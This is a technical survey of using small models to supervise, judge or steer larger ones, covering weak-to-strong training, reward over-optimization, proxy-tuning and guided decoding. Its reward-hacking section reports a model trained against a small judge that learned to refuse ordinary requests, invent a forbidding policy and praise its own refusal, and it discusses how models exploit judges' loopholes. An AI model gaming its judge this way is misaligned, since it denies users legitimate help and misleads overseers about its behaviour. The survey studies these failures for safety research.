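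Several of the agents' methods used the student's knowledge to filter the labels. One, which recovered 93%, searched the student's activations for a direction that separates true from false statements and gave more weight to examples where this direction matched the supervisor's label. Such methods need access to the student's internals, although the supervisor still provides only labels.

The 97% is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried random seeds and kept the best result. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming datasets, but a second one failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of measuring the model's own preferences was too crude.

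### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A student that fits its labels perfectly also reproduces every error in them. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students' agreement with their supervisors often exceeded the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

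A larger model can overcome a small judge's random mistakes more easily than its systematic ones. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in linear regression, a simplified setting, the student can filter out a teacher's random noise, but features the teacher cannot represent limit what the student can learn. If a small judge mislabels 10% of dangerous requests at random, a larger model can still learn the rule that fits the other 90%, but if the judge misses every dangerous request presented as fiction, the larger model can easily learn that pattern too.

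Students may also outperform their teachers because they have greater capacity, are regularized more strongly (which limits how closely they fit the labels) or stop training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reviews these explanations, then studies a student with none of these advantages. In one of its settings, limiting the number of labels is enough to keep the student from reproducing the teacher exactly. More labels from the same small judge might therefore not always help.

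Weak supervision becomes riskier when the model encounters inputs unlike its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that simple weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its supervisors in this case. Its alternative method learns how much weight to give each of several weak models. The method gave more accurate supervisors more weight and beat other methods by over 30% on the shifted tasks. *Trust Functions* (2026) also tries to learn when to trust a weak label, and warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilize training after such a shift. Both concerns apply to refusals, since people who want dangerous help often phrase their requests in unusual ways.

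### Exploiting the judge's scores

Reinforcement learning adds another problem because it searches for answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the judge overrates them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimized language models to score well on the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the 6-billion-parameter model, which they treated as the true one, rose and then fell.

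If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting version, the true score follows one of two curves:

best-of-n sampling: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Its true score peaks at d = α / (2β), where it equals α² / (4β), so halving β while α stays the same doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs.

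Larger reward models and more preference data gave better true scores, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the effect of data. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the same reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion did, which is encouraging for small judges. But this comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

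Training directly on preference pairs doesn't avoid over-optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger recent evidence in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the quality scores, from 0 to 9, that a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, would give. They then used these judges to train three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different tokenizer. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually received the maximum score from their judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

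Judges that reason before scoring can still reward bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B, trained by a reasoning judge with only 4 billion parameters, earned high scores from both its judge and gpt-oss-120b by learning to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add text praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing test.

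A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how well it resists exploitation. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, given scoring guidelines from gpt-oss-120b, scored 89.7, but the models trained with it still exploited it in the usual way.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw in a judge a model will exploit first. They multiply how often the model produces each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. They trained a small model against seven judges, and in all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product. Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, where a bad answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, which gives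 it a large advantage.

Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of the bad answers to the model's earlier training because it rarely produced them on its own. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often exploitation would arise naturally. But it suggests that developers should test the same small judge again when they pair it with a new larger model, since the new model may produce different kinds of bad answers.

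### Is judging easier than producing?

A small judge may be enough because recognizing a good answer often takes less ability than writing one. A reader can check that a number solves an equation without knowing how to find it, or notice an insult without being a good writer. Ji and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to assess than helpfulness, which would explain why their corrections improved harmlessness more. If Burns and colleagues are right that weak supervision can elicit abilities the larger model already has, the judge also doesn't need to teach new skills. On ordinary answers, Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge closely approximated a judge about 30 times its size.

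However, some answers are as hard to judge as to write. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of complicated code, which even people could not reliably check for safety. A small model that can't follow such code can only judge how it looks. Small judges may also be less impartial. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that smaller judges do this more. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B accepted more answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a much weaker model from the same family, than from Llama 3.1 70B.

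The argument that judging is easier also assumes that the answers were not selected to fool the judge, as they are in reinforcement learning. A small judge therefore seems reasonable for labelling a fixed set of answers by some visible behaviour, such as whether the model refused, but it is much riskier as the only source of reward in a long training run. Adding a stronger second judge is not enough of a safeguard, since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both missed a trick that Liu and colleagues found by reading the answers.

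## Adding a small model's tuning to a larger model's predictions

A small tuned model can also steer a larger model as it writes, without training it and with no judge to exploit. At each step, a program subtracts the small model's logits before tuning from its logits after tuning, then adds the difference to the larger model's logits. Liu and colleagues call this proxy-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues arrived at the same rule at about the same time and call it emulated fine-tuning.

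### Deriving the rule

The rule follows from the formula for an optimally tuned model, in which r is the reward and β the price of straying from the untuned model:

large tuned(y) = large untuned(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Reaching this optimum by training would take a lot of compute, and the reward may be unknown. But a small model that has already been through the tuning reveals the reward through its log-ratio:

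r(y) / β = log (small tuned(y) / small untuned(y)) + a constant for each prompt

Putting the second equation into the first removes both r and β:

combined(y) ∝ large untuned(y) · small tuned(y) / small untuned(y)

These are probabilities of whole answers. Applying the ratio to one token at a time instead, and rescaling the results to add up to one, gives the up-scaling formula of Mitchell and colleagues. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The softmax function ignores any constant added to every logit, so the rule for each token is simply

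combined logit = large untuned logit + (small tuned logit − small untuned logit)

Rescaling at every step is an approximation. Exact sampling would also favour tokens that lead to better continuations, which would require summing over every possible continuation of each candidate token. If the two untuned models were identical, each sum would equal 1 and the approximation would be exact. The error probably grows as the untuned models become less alike, so extra caution is warranted when they come from different laboratories.

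### A three-token example

Suppose a large untuned model is about to reply to a dangerous request and has only three possible first tokens. The logits in this table are invented.

| Token | Large untuned: logit / probability | Small untuned logit | Small tuned logit | Shift | Combined: logit / probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sure* | 2 / 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 / 0.17 |
| *Sorry* | 1 / 0.24 | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 | 2.5 / 0.77 |
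| *I* | 0 / 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0.06 |

The shift multiplies the ratio of *Sorry*'s probability to *Sure*'s by about 12, because exp(2.5) is about 12. *I* becomes slightly less likely even though its logit stays the same, because the three probabilities must sum to one.

The same shift can be too weak for a different large model. If the large model's logit for *Sure* were 5 instead of 2, the combined model would still start with *Sure* 81% of the time. Developers can multiply the shift by a strength setting, and doubling the shift here would lower that probability to 27%. Doubling the shift is the same as halving β in the objective.

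Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the shift from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA. The share of true answers rose throughout this range, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because a stronger shift made the model decline to answer more often.

Developers can also mix several shifts. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then combined their shifts in different proportions. This gave a smooth trade-off between the two qualities. Applying the mixed shifts to the 70B model improved the trade-off, according to GPT-4's ratings.

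### The original results with Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat and its untuned version to steer the untuned 13B and 70B models. The next table gives the 70B results. AlpacaFarm gives the model open-ended instructions and measures how often a judge prefers its answers. ToxiGen measures how often the model continues a list of hateful statements with another toxic one.

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B combined | 70B chat |
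|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, the method closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and chat models at 13B, and 88% at 70B. These figures make the method look better than it is, because the untuned models often fail to address the question. Measured the same way, the 7B chat model on its own closed about 87% of the gap at 13B and 76% at 70B.

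Someone who already has the small chat model would care more about the gap between it and the large chat model. At 70B, the combination recovered about 70% of that gap on AlpacaFarm, but only 31% on GSM8K and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Mitchell and colleagues used this stricter baseline and report that combining the models gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy, averaged over three model families. GPT-4, which counted the factual errors, agreed with crowd workers only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any error, although a careful check of 30 disagreements found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

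Of these tests, ToxiGen comes closest to testing refusals. In one published example, the untuned 13B model adds another insult to a list about disabled people, while the combined model objects to the list and declines to continue it. A small model's shift can therefore transfer this kind of behaviour almost completely to a larger model in the same family.

The shift also seems to affect style and reasoning more than facts. Liu and colleagues compared the two sides of each equation in GSM8K solutions. The shift raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where it gives the result. On TruthfulQA, the largest increases were for words in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide".

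The method worked less well for programming. The small tuned model, Code Llama 7B Python, had trained on large amounts of code and solved 68.9% of problems on one benchmark and 53.6% on another. Adding its shift to the 13B model gave 65.7% and 42.8%, and adding it to the 70B model gave 70.7% and 50.6%. Three of these four scores are lower than the small model's own. The method can also be read as adding the difference between the large and small untuned models' predictions to those of the small tuned model, and Liu and colleagues suspect that additional general pretraining does little for a model that has already specialized.

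### Why the method needed one vocabulary

The rule combines three logits for the same token, so all three models need the same vocabulary. Liu and colleagues point out that the tokenizers of closed models such as GPT-4 are often public, so a developer could build small models with the same vocabulary.

They did steer one closed model with a different tokenizer, GPT-3.5, but on a task that avoided most of the tokenizer mismatch. The interface returned only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where the only tokens that mattered were *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*.

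The small tuned model was Llama 2 7B, further trained on news articles found by searching for the test questions. This training raised its accuracy on the questions from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the resulting change in its predictions to GPT-3.5's predictions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. So a much weaker model from another laboratory can improve a stronger one, though the gain was small and the articles were chosen to be relevant to the test.

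### Steering Llama with OLMo, byte by byte

Hayase and colleagues used ByteSampler to convert all three models' predictions to next-byte probabilities, so the models don't need a shared vocabulary. The rule then shifts the logits of bytes instead of tokens. They used OLMo 2 1B Instruct and the untuned OLMo 2 1B, both from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), to steer Meta's untuned Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Combined |
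|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On GSM8K and MMLU, the combination did far better than either model alone. The untuned Llama's MMLU score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It saw no example questions and had to reason in writing before choosing an answer, so it probably struggled with the format more than with the questions. The combination most likely did better because OLMo's tuning added the format and the habit of reasoning to Llama's knowledge.

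The AlpacaEval row is harder to interpret. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to open-ended instructions with a reference model's, and the scores here are corrected for length. The combined model and the small model have the same score, which, taken at face value, means that steering a model eight times as large was no better than running the small model alone.

However, Hayase and colleagues write that the combined model consistently outperforms the small one, which doesn't fit a tie. The small model's documentation page, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, lists 9.1 on the same benchmark, 68.3 on GSM8K and 40.0 on MMLU. The last two are higher than the scores in the table. Test settings differ, but it would be odd for the small model to score lower in the table on two tests and 24 points higher on the third.

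One of the two 33.5s may therefore be a copying error, more likely the small model's score. If that score was really near 9, the combination greatly improved open-ended answers. If the combined score is the wrong one, the size of any improvement is unknown. Until someone reruns the test to check, the evidence for byte-level proxy-tuning comes only from the other two rows.

The documentation also suggests a smaller advantage on GSM8K. The combined model leads OLMo by about 25 points based on the scores in the table, but by only 8 based on Ai2's own figure. On MMLU, the lead is at least 19 points either way.

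Hayase and colleagues gave the tuned OLMo its chat template and the untuned models a plain question-and-answer format, so the shift includes the effect of different prompts as well as tuning. They also didn't compare the combination with Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the results don't show how much of the gap between the untuned Llama and Meta's version the method closed.

They also did not test refusals. The small model scores 87.6 on Ai2's safety tests, so it had some safety behaviour that could transfer, although Ai2 warns that OLMo 2 models have had limited safety training. Repeating the ToxiGen test with these three models would be a simple way to check whether such behaviour transfers from one laboratory's model to another's.

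### Reward models that score every token

Proxy-tuning needs both a tuned and an untuned version of the small model. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) replaces the pair with a single small reward model that scores each possible next token.

An ordinary reward model scores finished answers. To guide generation with one, a program must either use it to score unfinished answers, which it never saw in training, or complete an answer for every candidate token before scoring it. With 7-billion-parameter models, one method that completes the answers took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while GenARM took 7 seconds.

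GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, and the reward for an answer is the answer's log probability:

r(y) = Σ log reward model(t), summing over the tokens of the answer

Training uses the same preference pairs and Bradley–Terry formula as an ordinary reward model. It raises the log probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. When the large model writes, the program computes

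combined(t) ∝ large(t) · reward model(t)^(1/β)

where β again sets how strongly the reward counts.

Xu and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log probability doesn't limit which rewards can be used. For any reward r, dividing exp(r(y)) by its sum over all possible answers gives a probability. The logarithm of that probability differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, which cancels when comparing answers to the same prompt. The proof applies to whole answers, so choosing one token at a time is still an approximation, as in proxy-tuning.

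Subtracting the untuned small model's logits cancels everything the two small models have in common, such as a tendency to favor common words. GenARM skips this subtraction, so its reward model's general tendencies in predicting text may influence the result along with the preferences it learned.

In their main test of weak supervision, Xu and colleagues trained a 7B-parameter reward model and used it to guide Tulu 2 models with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. They compared the guided models with DPO-trained versions of the same models. At 70B, guidance recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO when the judge compared answers with those of Tulu 2 7B. When the judge compared answers with GPT-4's, guidance recovered over 60% with a length correction and about 50% without one.

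Best-of-16 sampling with an ordinary 7B reward model is simpler than GenARM and was competitive with it. It lost to GenARM in direct comparisons at every size, but on the length-corrected comparison with GPT-4 it scored higher than both GenARM and the 70B model after DPO. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher score to its shorter answers. Best-of-16 multiplies the large model's computation by 16, but it works with any two tokenizers because it needs only text.

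GenARM needs a shared vocabulary because its formula multiplies two probabilities for the same token. Xu and colleagues describe the reward model as something developers can pair with different large models without retraining, but every pair they tested came from a single model family. Converting both models to bytes should remove the restriction, as it did for proxy-tuning, but none of these experiments tested this.

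### Access and running costs

Like the teacher in on-policy distillation, the large model in proxy-tuning must have open weights or a cooperative owner, because it has to supply probabilities after words it would not have generated. A short list of its most likely tokens isn't enough for a reliable safeguard. If *Sorry* is missing from the list, the program can't compute that word's combined probability, however much the small model's tuning shifts it.

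The method also requires the untuned version of the small model, which some developers do not release. A different untuned model of the same size would not work, because the subtraction would then include every other difference between the two models as well as the effect of tuning. GenARM avoids this requirement but needs preference data and a training run.

Generating each token takes one run of the large model and two of the small one. If compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, two 7B models add about 20% to the compute of a 70B model, and two 1B models add about 25% to that of an 8B model. Generating one byte at a time slows all three models further.

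Mitchell and colleagues recovered much of the lost speed with speculative decoding, which works as follows:

1. The small tuned model writes a block of several tokens.
2. The two untuned models each process the whole block in one run.
3. The program computes the combined probabilities and keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement.
4. It replaces the first rejected token with the combined model's choice and starts a new block.

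The shortcut does not change the output. For Llama 2 at 7B and 70B, the best block size raised the speed on one set of questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second. The 70B model alone generated 9.3 tokens per second. The speedup is this large because the combined model differs from the small tuned model at so few steps. Hayase and colleagues list a byte-level version as future work.

### When the small model misunderstands the text

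The small models compute the shift from the text so far, so it can only reflect what they can interpret. Suppose a user hides a dangerous request in code that the large model can interpret but the small ones cannot. The tuned and untuned small models would then probably make similar predictions, so the shift would be close to zero. In the three-token example, the large model would still begin with *Sure* 67% of the time.

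The opposite mistake is also possible. If the small tuned model refuses any question that contains the word *kill*, its shift will push the large model towards refusing a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The rule adds this shift even if the large model interprets the question correctly. The large model would still answer only if its original probability of answering were high enough to outweigh the shift.

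Rare tokens can cause errors even in harmless text. Suppose the small untuned model gives a token a probability of one in a million, and the large untuned model gives it one in a thousand. The rule multiplies the small tuned model's probability for that token by 1,000. This is useful if the large model has learned a fact that the small one hasn't, but models estimate tiny probabilities poorly, and a small absolute error in the small untuned model's figure can change the result tenfold.

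Mitchell and colleagues tried to limit this by adjusting the small tuned model's probabilities only for its most likely tokens. Adjusting only the tokens that made up 95% of its probability reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but thresholds of 90% and 80% raised them to about 0.35. The problem could be worse when the models come from different laboratories, because the untuned models then differ in training data as well as size.

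Most of these experiments also steered untuned models, whereas a developer supervising another laboratory's model would usually be working with a tuned one. The rule still works mathematically, because the derivation can start from the large tuned model. The result would keep whatever behaviour the other laboratory had trained into the model and add the small model's shift. The only experiment on a tuned model used GPT-3.5 and covered a single token of a news quiz.

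## Guiding a larger model word by word or passage by passage

A small model can also steer a larger one through text, either by writing some of the words or by choosing among passages the larger model drafts. Each model splits the text with its own tokenizer, so these methods don't require the shared vocabulary or byte conversion that proxy-tuning needs.

### Supplying one word at a time

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, let a large untuned model write most of the answer and turn to a small tuned model, the guide, only where the large one is unsure:

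1. Compute the large model's probability for its most likely next token.
2. If this probability reaches a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4, add the token to the answer and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, have the guide continue the answer for up to 16 tokens.
4. If the guide ends the answer within those tokens, add everything it wrote and stop. If not, add only its first word and return to step 1.

In one example, Llama 2 70B is asked how many of 43 students failed to make a basketball team. On its own, it immediately gives a wrong number. When a smaller chat model starts the answer with *Sure, I'd* and later adds *So, let's*, the large model works through the problem and gets it right.

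The guide supplies whole words because the larger model can extend a single token into a different word. When the guide supplied only the token *Sure*, Llama 2 tended to complete it to *Surely*, which usually led to a worse answer. Ending each contribution at a space also makes it easier to combine models with different tokenizers.

The guide only has to return text. The large model's interface has to give the top token's probability and be able to continue a partly written answer, which rules out OpenAI's most capable models.

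In most tests, the guide generated only about 10% of the tokens. With Llama 2 7B Chat guiding the 70B model, the method added about 15% to the computation. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, it scored 5 to 10 points higher than proxy-tuning for each of three model families. However, this version of proxy-tuning considered only tokens among the 100 most likely in all three of its models, which may have lowered its scores.

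### Guides from another model family

Fei and colleagues tested guides from three families on the untuned Gemma 2 27B.

| Guide | Guide alone: GSM8K / MMLU | Gemma 2 27B with guide: GSM8K / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.7 / 17.7 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 14.1 / 49.8 | 43.3 / 64.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25.5 / 40.9 | 65.3 / 67.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 63.8 / 57.5 | 74.6 / 66.8 |

Google's own tuned version of Gemma 2 27B scored 85.4 on GSM8K and 75.1 on MMLU.

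The rise from 6.7 to 65.3 with the Llama guide overstates what the guide contributed. Gemma's unguided MMLU score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the untuned model often failed to answer the question at all. On GSM8K, the grader read the last number in the response, so a model that answered correctly and then invented another problem would probably have been marked wrong.

If the gap to the tuned 27B model is measured from the guide's own score instead, the Llama guide and Gemma together closed 66% of it on GSM8K and 76% on MMLU. The Llama guide was far worse at mathematics than the small Gemma model, but using it as the guide instead lowered the combined score by only 9 points. The large model apparently did most of the mathematics. In a separate test within the Gemma family, a larger base model helped a great deal more than a larger guide, which barely helped.

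### The claim that tuning changes only a few words

The method relies on the idea that alignment is largely superficial: tuning mostly changes a few stylistic words and leaves knowledge and reasoning as they were. To test this, Fei and colleagues had tuned models write answers and labelled a position alignment-related if the tuned model's first choice was not among the untuned model's three most likely tokens. The untuned model was usually unsure at these positions, with confidence below 0.5 at over 80% of them, compared with 11% of all positions. Most of the words that guides supplied were formatting or transitions, such as *Great*, *Here* or the number of a list item.

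Small and large tuned models also tend to agree at these positions. For Llama 2 and Gemma 2, the large tuned model's first choice was among the small one's top three 58% to 88% of the time, depending on the task. For OLMo, the figure was only 38% to 47%.

But the number of changed words is a poor measure of their importance. The test followed the tuned model's own answer, so once that answer began with *I cannot*, the untuned model could continue the refusal. The two models would then disagree at only one or two positions, even if the untuned model would have given dangerous instructions on its own. Song, Wei and colleagues similarly observe in *Well Begun is Half Done* that the difficulty of producing an aligned answer is concentrated at its beginning, so they have a small aligned model draft the opening.

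Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions, and say they have not thoroughly tested broader concerns such as human values, bias or false statements. They did test safety within each model family, and GPT-4o rated the guided models about as highly as the tuned ones. For everyday requests, however, a prompt with three example answers worked about as well as a guide, scoring 4.39 out of 5 for Llama 2, against 4.24 with Nudging.

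The threshold is a more serious weakness when the model should refuse a request. In the three-token example used for proxy-tuning, the large model has a 67% chance of answering the dangerous request with *Sure*. That is above the threshold, so Nudging would not consult the guide and would leave the probability unchanged.

### When guidance makes the answer worse

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Nudging on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using six benchmarks. Some pairs did worse than the large model alone, even when both models came from the same family. Qwen guides lowered the scores of larger Qwen models on every benchmark. Results for the same large model also depended on the guide. Llama 3.1 8B solved 27 of 100 GSM8K problems with Qwen3 1.7B as its guide and 59 with Gemma 3 1B.

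Pairs in which the guide wrote more than about 20% of the tokens generally did worse, and this correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues suggest that the guide's errors compound. If the guide writes a plus sign where the solution needs a minus sign, the large model's next predictions become less certain, so the program takes more words from the same unreliable guide.

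Limiting interventions by ignoring the guide once it had written 15% of the tokens lowered GSM8K scores for all four pairs tested, in one case from 67% to 58%. A high intervention rate therefore seems to be a symptom of bad guidance. It's still a useful warning sign, because developers can measure it on a small sample before running a full evaluation.

Gan and colleagues also checked whether vocabulary overlap predicts success. They measured how often the guide's suggested token was among the large model's 50 most likely tokens, and found no significant correlation with performance on any benchmark. But they had only nine pairs of models, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.67 in absolute value to be significant. The result rules out a very strong relationship, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

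### Blending the two predictions

Their remedy, BlendIn, averages the two models' next-token probabilities wherever the large model is unsure. If G and B are the highest probabilities that the guide and the large model give any token, the guide's weight is

weight = G / (G + B) + 0.1 · large(guide's top token), capped at 1

and the blended probability of each token is

blended(t) = weight · guide(t) + (1 − weight) · large(t)

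The program then adds the token with the highest blended probability.

Suppose the guide gives *Sorry* 40% and *Sure* 35%, while the large model gives *Sorry* 10% and *Sure* 38%. With a guide weight of 0.52, the blended probabilities are 26% for *Sorry* and 36% for *Sure*. Nudging would have used *Sorry*, but BlendIn picks *Sure*. Blending helps if the guide is wrong about a calculation, but here it overrides a refusal the guide favoured.

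Blending also brings back the tokenizer problem, because models from different families can blend probabilities only for the tokens they share. The program needs a long list of probabilities from both models; Gan and colleagues used the top 100.

The improvements do not clearly outweigh these drawbacks. The headline 50% improvement is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 prompts from XSTest, a safety benchmark for detecting excessive refusals. On the full test sets, three pairs had the same GSM8K scores with BlendIn as with Nudging, and the largest gain on any benchmark was 0.02, well within the margin of error.

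Some of the reported scores are also inconsistent. With Llama guiding Gemma, Nudging scored 0.10 on the XSTest sample but 0.90 on the full set, so the scoring probably differed. For Qwen guiding Llama on the full GSM8K set, the paper reports BlendIn's score with default settings as 0.29 in one place and 0.12 in another. The evidence that guides can do harm is more convincing than the evidence that blending fixes it.

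### Intervening only when the guide is certain

Another approach is to check the guide's confidence. An earlier method, MARA, used a tiny guide with 4 million parameters to accept or reject every token the large model proposed. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that this guide's decisions were usually close to 50/50, and proposes letting it intervene only when its decision is confident and the word carries meaning.

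The TUSA method multiplies two numbers for each proposed token. The first is log 2 minus the entropy of the guide's decision, which is zero when the guide gives rejection a probability of 50%, 0.005 at 55%, and 0.37 at 90%. The second is higher for words that appear in fewer documents, so *trafficking* counts for much more than *the*. If the product exceeds a threshold based on its recent average, the guide's decision applies, and the next most likely token replaces a rejected one. Otherwise, the large model's token is kept.

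The method skipped about half of the interventions. On three safety benchmarks, a judge model preferred its answers to MARA's by up to 15.6 percentage points (wins minus losses). This overall preference combines helpfulness and harmlessness. In the 15.6-point case, with Mistral 7B v0.1, helpfulness rose by 36.2 points but harmlessness fell by 5.5. Harmlessness was lower than with MARA in eight of nine comparisons using Mistral models, by up to 19.6 points, but higher in five of six using Llama models.

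So at least for Mistral, some of the skipped interventions had been preventing harm. When the guide is uncertain, TUSA relies on the large model, but uncertainty can also be a reason to take more care, for example by sending the request to a stronger judge. The guide can also be wrong when it is confident.

Nudging works through text, but TUSA's guide uses the large model's internal state, so the guide would probably need retraining for a model with a different architecture. Zhu and colleagues tested large models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

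### Choosing among passages

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, have the large model write several versions of each passage and use two small models, one tuned and one untuned, to choose among them. The score of a partial answer is

score = log small tuned(text) − log small untuned(text)

which is the log-ratio that serves as an implied reward, applied before the answer is finished. Suppose the tuned model gives one passage a probability of 0.002 and the untuned model gives it 0.0005, while the figures for another passage are 0.01 and 0.02. The first passage scores log 4, or 1.39, and the second scores −0.69. The first wins even though the tuned model finds it less likely, because tuning made it more likely than before.

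The search works as follows:

1. Keep a small number of partial answers, W.
2. Have the large model write K continuations of each, all L tokens long.
3. Convert the results to plain text, split them with the small models' tokenizer and score them.
4. Keep the W highest-scoring partial answers and repeat until they are complete, then return the best one.

Unlike an ordinary reward model's score, the log-ratio has a theoretical justification on unfinished text. If the small tuned model is optimal for its reward, the log-ratio of a partial answer measures how much the prospects for a high final reward have improved since the start. This assumes that the small tuned model will finish the answer, but here the large model does, so the score is only an approximation.

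Zhou and colleagues tested the search on AlpacaEval 2 with two pairs of 7-billion-parameter guides. Unlike most of the proxy-tuning experiments, this test steered large models that their developers had already tuned. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The tuned guides, Zephyr and Tulu 2, scored 13.2 and 9.5 on their own. In the best-of-N column, the same small models choose among N complete answers.

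| Large model | Alone | Best of N: Zephyr / Tulu | Search: Zephyr / Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 13.1 / 11.6 | 13.7 / 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 17.6 / 16.7 | 19.1 / 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 / 22.4 | 27.2 / 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 / 36.0 | 37.9 / 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 / 18.6 | 20.1 / 19.8 |

The search improved every model, including those whose tokenizer differed from the guides'. This is good evidence that a weak model can improve a stronger, already tuned one from another developer. The gains of 3 to 5 points are modest for a test with 805 prompts, but they occurred in all ten combinations. AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, so the result doesn't show whether the search would prevent harmful answers.

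The main drawback is that the large model generates text that the program then discards. At each step, the 7B and 8B models wrote 16 continuations and the 70B models and GPT-3.5 wrote four, so they generated about 16 times and four times as much text as normal, respectively. Shorter passages give the small models more control but require more frequent scoring. Zhou and colleagues used longer passages of 100 tokens for GPT-3.5 because the interface had to process the whole text again at every call.

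### Tree search and a guide with 0.5 billion parameters

Weak-to-strong search permanently drops a partial answer once others score higher. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps every partial answer in a tree, so the search can return to an earlier branch. Each round picks a promising branch, has the large model extend it in several ways, and scores the new passages with the same log-ratio. The best score then passes back up the tree. A bonus favours branches that the search has rarely visited and places where the large model is uncertain. At the end, the search uses the small models to choose among the most promising complete answers.

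Ding and colleagues tested how small the guides can be by using the tuned and untuned Qwen2.5 0.5B to steer eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Tulu families. Two reward models, which use different scales, rated the answers. The table gives the average change in score from each large model's normal output, and the number of models that improved.

| Method | OpenAssistant reward model | UltraRM |
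|---|---|---|
| Best of N | +0.06, 6 of 8 | +0.05, 6 of 8 |
| Weak-to-strong search | −0.41, 1 of 8 | −1.01, 4 of 8 |
| W2S-AlignTree | +0.07, 6 of 8 | +0.66, 7 of 8 |

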